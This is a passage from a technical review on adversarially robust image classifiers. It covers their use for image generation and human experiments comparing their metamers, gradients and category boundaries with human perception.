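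Random noise should have a similar but weaker effect, because it sometimes raises the energy. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with ordinary classifiers trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers trained with strong noise could draw recognizable cars, birds and ships, while those trained with weak noise could not, although both had almost the same accuracy. This fits the result for randomized smoothing and shows that averaging over noisy copies during the search is not essential.

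The theory is incomplete, however, because adversarial training cannot by itself determine where E(x, y) is low. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score shifts E(x, y) by −g(x) but leaves the loss unchanged at every image, attacked or not. Zhu and colleagues observed that the energy does fall around real photos in trained networks, so the architecture or the optimizer must be partly responsible.

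They also designed a training method, JEAT, that shapes the energy directly. Compared with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised the Inception Score from 7.50 to 8.80 and lowered FID from 60.90 to 38.24. JEAT also trains the network to model the images themselves, so the improvement does not show how much of the original effect the energy account explains.

### From aligned gradients to robustness

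If robustness and aligned gradients go together, training for the gradients might produce the robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tried this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained only on unmodified photos and added a penalty to the usual loss whenever the gradient for a class pointed away from a target direction. Their best targets came from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes a noisy image x more likely to belong to class y is the difference between two quantities that such a model can estimate:

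∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, the new method raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 from 0% for standard training to 55.39%, close to the 60.82% from adversarial training. Clean accuracy was lower, at 78.56% compared with 86.79%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the new method reached 65.96% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.04% for adversarial training.

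A much cruder target, pointing from each photo toward the average image of the class, still gave 47.25% on CIFAR-10. An average image is a poor model of human perception, so much of the robustness may come from making the gradients simple and consistent, whether or not they match what people see. The experiments show that this kind of training produces both aligned gradients and robustness, but not that any classifier with aligned gradients must be robust.

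### Is robust training necessary?

*Direct Ascent Synthesis*, by Fort and Whitaker (2025), generates images from ordinary CLIP models, with no adversarial training, by changing how it searches for an image. The program represents the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusts them all together so that the image's embedding matches that of a written prompt. Changing a coarse layer affects a large area of the picture, so the search can no longer match the prompt with fine noise alone. At each of 100 steps, the program also averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each with random noise and a random shift.

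The results include recognizable landscapes, city scenes and flags. In one comparison, adjusting the pixels directly produced noise, while adding the random copies and using three CLIP models produced some structure. Only the full method produced a coherent picture. Standard networks therefore contain enough information to draw objects, and robust training is not the only way to extract it.

The search does borrow from robustness, because it averages gradients over noisy copies, as randomized smoothing does. Fort and Whitaker also report only example images, with no Inception Score or FID, and some CLIP models worked badly for reasons they could not identify. Their result undermines the claim that a classifier must be robust to generate images, but not the more modest claim that robust training makes a very simple search sufficient.

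### Robust classifiers in newer generators

Some researchers now train one network to classify, resist attacks and generate images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training brings the energies of clean and attacked images together, while joint energy-based models, which learn to classify and generate at once, do the same for clean and generated images. Their method, EB-JDAT, aligns the energies of all three kinds of image. Its best CIFAR-10 version has 90.39% accuracy on clean images, 66.30% accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42. Another joint model in their comparison generates better images, with an FID of 17.38, but has only 29.63% accuracy under attack.

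Their comparisons also show how much a robust classifier's images depend on the seed. WEAT, an earlier robust training method, had an FID of 30.74 with seeds built from the main patterns of variation in the data, and 177.92 with the seeds that Jiang and colleagues used for their own model. Santurkar and colleagues' class-specific blurs probably contributed a good deal to the quality of their images too.

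In other work, the classifier only assists a dedicated generator. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, and a classifier's gradient can steer each step toward a chosen class. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained a robust classifier on noisy images for this purpose. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with a standard classifier and 2.85 with the robust one, so most of the gain came from using any classifier. Their survey is a useful check on these scores, because following a classifier's gradients may fool Inception and make the FID misleadingly good. People in the survey preferred the images made with the robust classifier.

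*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, by Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), uses an adversarially trained classifier for a different purpose, to correct errors in a flow-matching model. Such a model moves random noise toward an image along a learned path, and small errors build up. Running the model backward from real photos shows where the path should have gone. Bojan and colleagues trained the classifier to tell points on the two paths apart, then used its gradient to nudge new images toward the path from real photos. With five corrections, FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable and extra corrections did not reliably help. A network trained to estimate the correction by removing noise reached a slightly better FID of 3.37 without adversarial training.

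## Do robust models use the same visual features as people?

Engstrom and colleagues judged their reconstructions by eye. Later researchers showed similar images to people outside the lab and counted their answers. These later experiments test three claims about a robust model, any one of which could be true without the others: that people recognize its metamers, that the changes it responds to also change what people see, and that its boundaries between categories fall where people's do.

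### Recognizing metamers

A metamer is an image that a model represents in nearly the same way as another image, whether or not people see them as alike. Reconstructions made by representation inversion are metamers of their target photos. If people cannot tell what a reconstruction shows, the model is insensitive to differences that matter to people.

The prior argument gives a reason to expect recognizable metamers but doesn't guarantee them. Robustness requires a model to give the same answer for images that look the same to people. The metamer test checks the converse, whether images that produce the same response in the model also look alike to people. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" never changes its answer under attack, yet all pictures are metamers of one another at its output.

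Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues ran a simple version of the test in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023). For each network, they started from random noise and inverted the representations of 100 photos. They then showed crowdworkers each reconstruction and asked whether it looked more like the target photo or the starting noise. The table gives the share of answers that picked the target.

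| Dataset | Network | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 98.7% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception v3 | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 38.8% | 0.2% |

This is an easy test, since even a faint trace of the target should look more like the photo than noise does. In a harder version, people matched each reconstruction to one of three photos chosen for their similarity. They were right 97.1% of the time for the robust ResNet-50, compared with 33% for guessing, so its reconstructions keep enough detail to tell similar photos apart.

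The robust VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is the exception. It was nearly as accurate under attack as the robust ResNet-18 (48.4% versus 50.9%), but people matched far fewer of its reconstructions to the target. Robustness therefore doesn't ensure that people can match a model's reconstructions. Architecture alone doesn't explain the result either, because a robust VGG16 did well on ImageNet.

### Metamers that a plain search misses

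A search returns only one of the many images that share a representation. Nanda and colleagues therefore also looked for metamers that do not resemble the target:

minimize over x the value of ‖R(x) − R(x₂)‖₂ / ‖R(x₂)‖₂ − λ·LPIPS(x, x₂)

Here x₂ is the target photo, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and LPIPS is an automated measure of how different two images look, computed from the early layers of a neural network. The search succeeded on both robust and standard models. For each of the 14 networks in the table, only 0% to 14% of the resulting images were closer to the target than to the noise.

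The search worked against LPIPS, the same measure used to score the images, so some images that a person would match to their targets may have failed the LPIPS test. Even on ordinary reconstructions from the robust ResNet-50, LPIPS picked the target only about 54% of the time, while people picked it 99.5% of the time. The LPIPS percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people would judge the images. But the published examples from a robust network look nothing like their targets, which shows that a robust model can have unrecognizable metamers. The plain search tends not to find them.

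### A harder recognition task

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, including Mądry, tested whether people could recognize metamers, which are images generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network as a photo does. They made metamers of 400 photos at several stages of each network, and kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photo's far better than chance and the network gave both the same label. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose among 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and knife. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

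For ten standard networks, recognition fell from one stage to the next and ended near chance, about 6%. Some of these networks had learned from datasets much larger than ImageNet, but that did not help. Training without labels did not help either, and neither did training on images with altered textures to make a network rely more on shape.

Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks were more recognizable than those from the standard networks. As a control, Feather and colleagues trained other networks on random perturbations of the same size, and these did not show the benefit. So the improvement depends on training with worst-case perturbations, not just on training with altered images.

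They also added a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard network. This made its metamers easier to recognize, but they were still harder to recognize than a robust network's metamers made without the penalty. This is better evidence for Engstrom and colleagues' claim than their own comparison with regularized visualizations, because the networks had the same architecture and people judged the metamers.

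Even so, late-stage metamers from every robust network remained less recognizable than natural photos. The task may partly explain the gap from 99.5%, since naming an object after a brief glimpse is much harder than choosing between a photo and noise. Feather and colleagues also went one stage past the representation, to the class scores, which can discard more of the image.

### Does more robustness help?

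Robustness correlated with metamer recognizability across 26 networks of all kinds (rank correlation ρ = 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). A sample of 25 may be too small to detect a moderate relationship, so this result does not show that the degree of robustness is irrelevant.

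A more direct test compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network. One filters out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, which prevents a distortion called aliasing. The other begins with filters modeled on the brain's primary visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognized the anti-aliasing network's metamers much more often. This advantage was mainly in the middle stages and was small at the end.

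Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The metamers that people could not recognize were mostly unrecognizable to the other networks too. A standard network is therefore insensitive to differences that affect recognition by both people and other networks. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks, which would partly explain why robust models look more human.

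Feather and colleagues accept that each person could have private quirks too, which nobody can find without access to the brain's internal responses. But they argue that such quirks are not an unavoidable feature of recognition, because changes to training and architecture reduced them considerably in models.

### Changing what people see

The images in the 2018 and 2019 papers suggested that following a robust model's gradient adds features people recognize. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured the effect on 119 people. They used PGD on ResNet-50 networks to alter photos, pushing the network either away from the correct class or toward a chosen one. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet.

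With an ℓ2 budget of 30, images altered using a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the alterations targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The targeted result is more informative because a perturbation could change people's answers just by degrading the image, but that would not make them choose a specific target class such as "crab".

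A budget of 30 is ten times the one used to train the network. Spread evenly, it changes each channel value by about 20 levels out of 255, so people can usually see that the photo has been altered. It is still much less than the typical distance between two ImageNet photos, which is about 130, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognizing an object. Within the same budget, blending in a real photo of the target class had almost no effect, and neither did perturbations made with a standard network. Following the robust network's gradient was therefore an unusually efficient way to change what people saw.

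The effect did not depend on familiar starting images. Perturbations aimed at a chosen class succeeded 51% of the time on photos of the same animals from other sources, 55% on arbitrary pictures from the internet and 70% on random noise. Perturbations disrupted people's answers about as often at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing alone does not explain the result.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start. This is fairer than comparing them with the network that guided the changes, since the attack used that network's gradients. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted the second network. At sizes in between, many images change class for the network but not for people.

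The effect on people also depended on the strength of adversarial training. It was strongest for networks trained with a budget of 3, somewhat weaker for those trained with 10, and much weaker for those trained with 1. Srinivas and colleagues' account of aligned gradients predicts a peak at an intermediate budget, but three budgets are too few to test this properly.

These experiments show that a robust model's gradients can lead to features people use. Because every perturbation came from the model, the experiments leave open whether every change that alters a person's answer would also alter the model's.

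### Where people and models draw the line

Two observers can use the same features and still categorize an image differently. Suppose positive scores mean "dog" and negative scores mean "cat", and an animal's ears score +1 and its fur −1. An observer who gives the ears twice the weight of the fur gets 2 − 1 = 1 and answers "dog". One who gives the fur twice the weight of the ears gets 1 − 2 = −1 and answers "cat". They agree whenever the ears and fur favor the same answer. To tell the observers apart, an experimenter therefore needs images in which the two features conflict.

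Controversial stimuli are images made for this purpose, by searching for inputs on which models confidently disagree. In their November 2026 study, Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 of them using four robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each image they assigned one class, A, to one classifier and a different class, B, to another, and minimized

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

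where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. The score is near zero only if both classifiers are confident in their different answers. To get images with object-like forms, they did not adjust pixels. They adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, including the mix of the two classes it was asked to draw, and used an evolutionary search that needs no gradients.

Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of nine people matched the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

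The figure near 50% is weaker evidence against human-like perception than it looks. When two models give opposite answers to a two-way choice, every human answer matches exactly one of them, so their average agreement with people must be 50%. Each of the four classifiers was tested on the same number of images, and their scores average 50.0%. Four models that almost always matched human judgments would get the same average, provided the search could find the rare images on which the models disagree with one another.

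The design allowed one model to do well at the expense of the others. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images targeting it. With real people, no classifier came close to that score, so none of them has human category boundaries. The experiment's scores don't show how common the mistakes are.

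Another 17 robust models, which were not used to make the images, provide a more telling comparison. On average, a model agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these models agreed only 67.2% of the time, so the models had no strong common boundary of their own. Agreement with people did not rise significantly with a model's robustness, clean accuracy or size.

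The 14-point gap could be much smaller on ordinary photos, because the images were still selected for disagreement among robust models. The study also didn't include standard models, so it does not show whether robust training moves the boundaries closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with small images in which people tended to agree with a robust model when it disagreed with a standard one. Robust training may therefore improve the boundaries but still leave them far from human ones.

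The type of robustness may also matter. The four classifiers were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, while the 2019 papers mostly used ℓ2. Gaziv and colleagues found that ℓ∞-trained networks were significantly worse at steering people toward a chosen class. Nanda and colleagues also got low LPIPS scores for the metamers of two ℓ∞-trained ImageNet networks (13% and 0%, against 42% and 51% for ℓ2 versions), though they trained the ℓ∞ networks with a method that takes less computation. The boundary results may therefore understate how closely models like Engstrom and colleagues' match human perception.

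### How much does a robust model accept as a cat?

Controversial stimuli probe the border between two categories. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how much a single category takes in. They considered all the images to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from random pixels and followed the gradient until the probability passed the threshold. They then measured how widely the samples spread, using the participation ratio:

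(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the jth principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the standard network's ratio of about 3,060 means that the samples spread in almost every direction. The ratio was about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks and about 10 for real photos of one class. ImageNet showed the same trend, with a ratio above 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for real photos.

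Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But the participation ratio doesn't measure volume, and strictly speaking, every network's set has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to an image in the set leaves it in the set. Real photos are also a narrow stand-in for human categories, since people recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures too. Comparing networks with each other is safer, and it shows that robust training greatly reduces the range of noise-like images, found by searching from random pixels, that a network confidently labels "cat".

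Most of the samples still looked like noise, even from quite robust networks. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced nothing recognizable, while the network with 71% produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, all from classes with participation ratios of 140 or less. Salvatore and colleagues judged the samples by eye and did not run a human experiment. Their search started from uniform noise and stopped once the classifier was confident, whereas Santurkar and colleagues started from blurs with a class's typical colors. Even if a robust classifier can draw a class, the images it confidently assigns to that class may not all look right.

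The claim about perturbations has the strongest support of the three. Robust gradients can shift what people see toward a chosen category, though people are less sensitive than the models. The claim about metamers holds when robust models are compared with standard ones, and for many of the metamers that an ordinary search finds, but not for every robust network or every metamer. The claim about category boundaries fails for the ℓ∞-trained models that Reznik and colleagues tested. Robust models may still use many of the same features as people but combine them differently.
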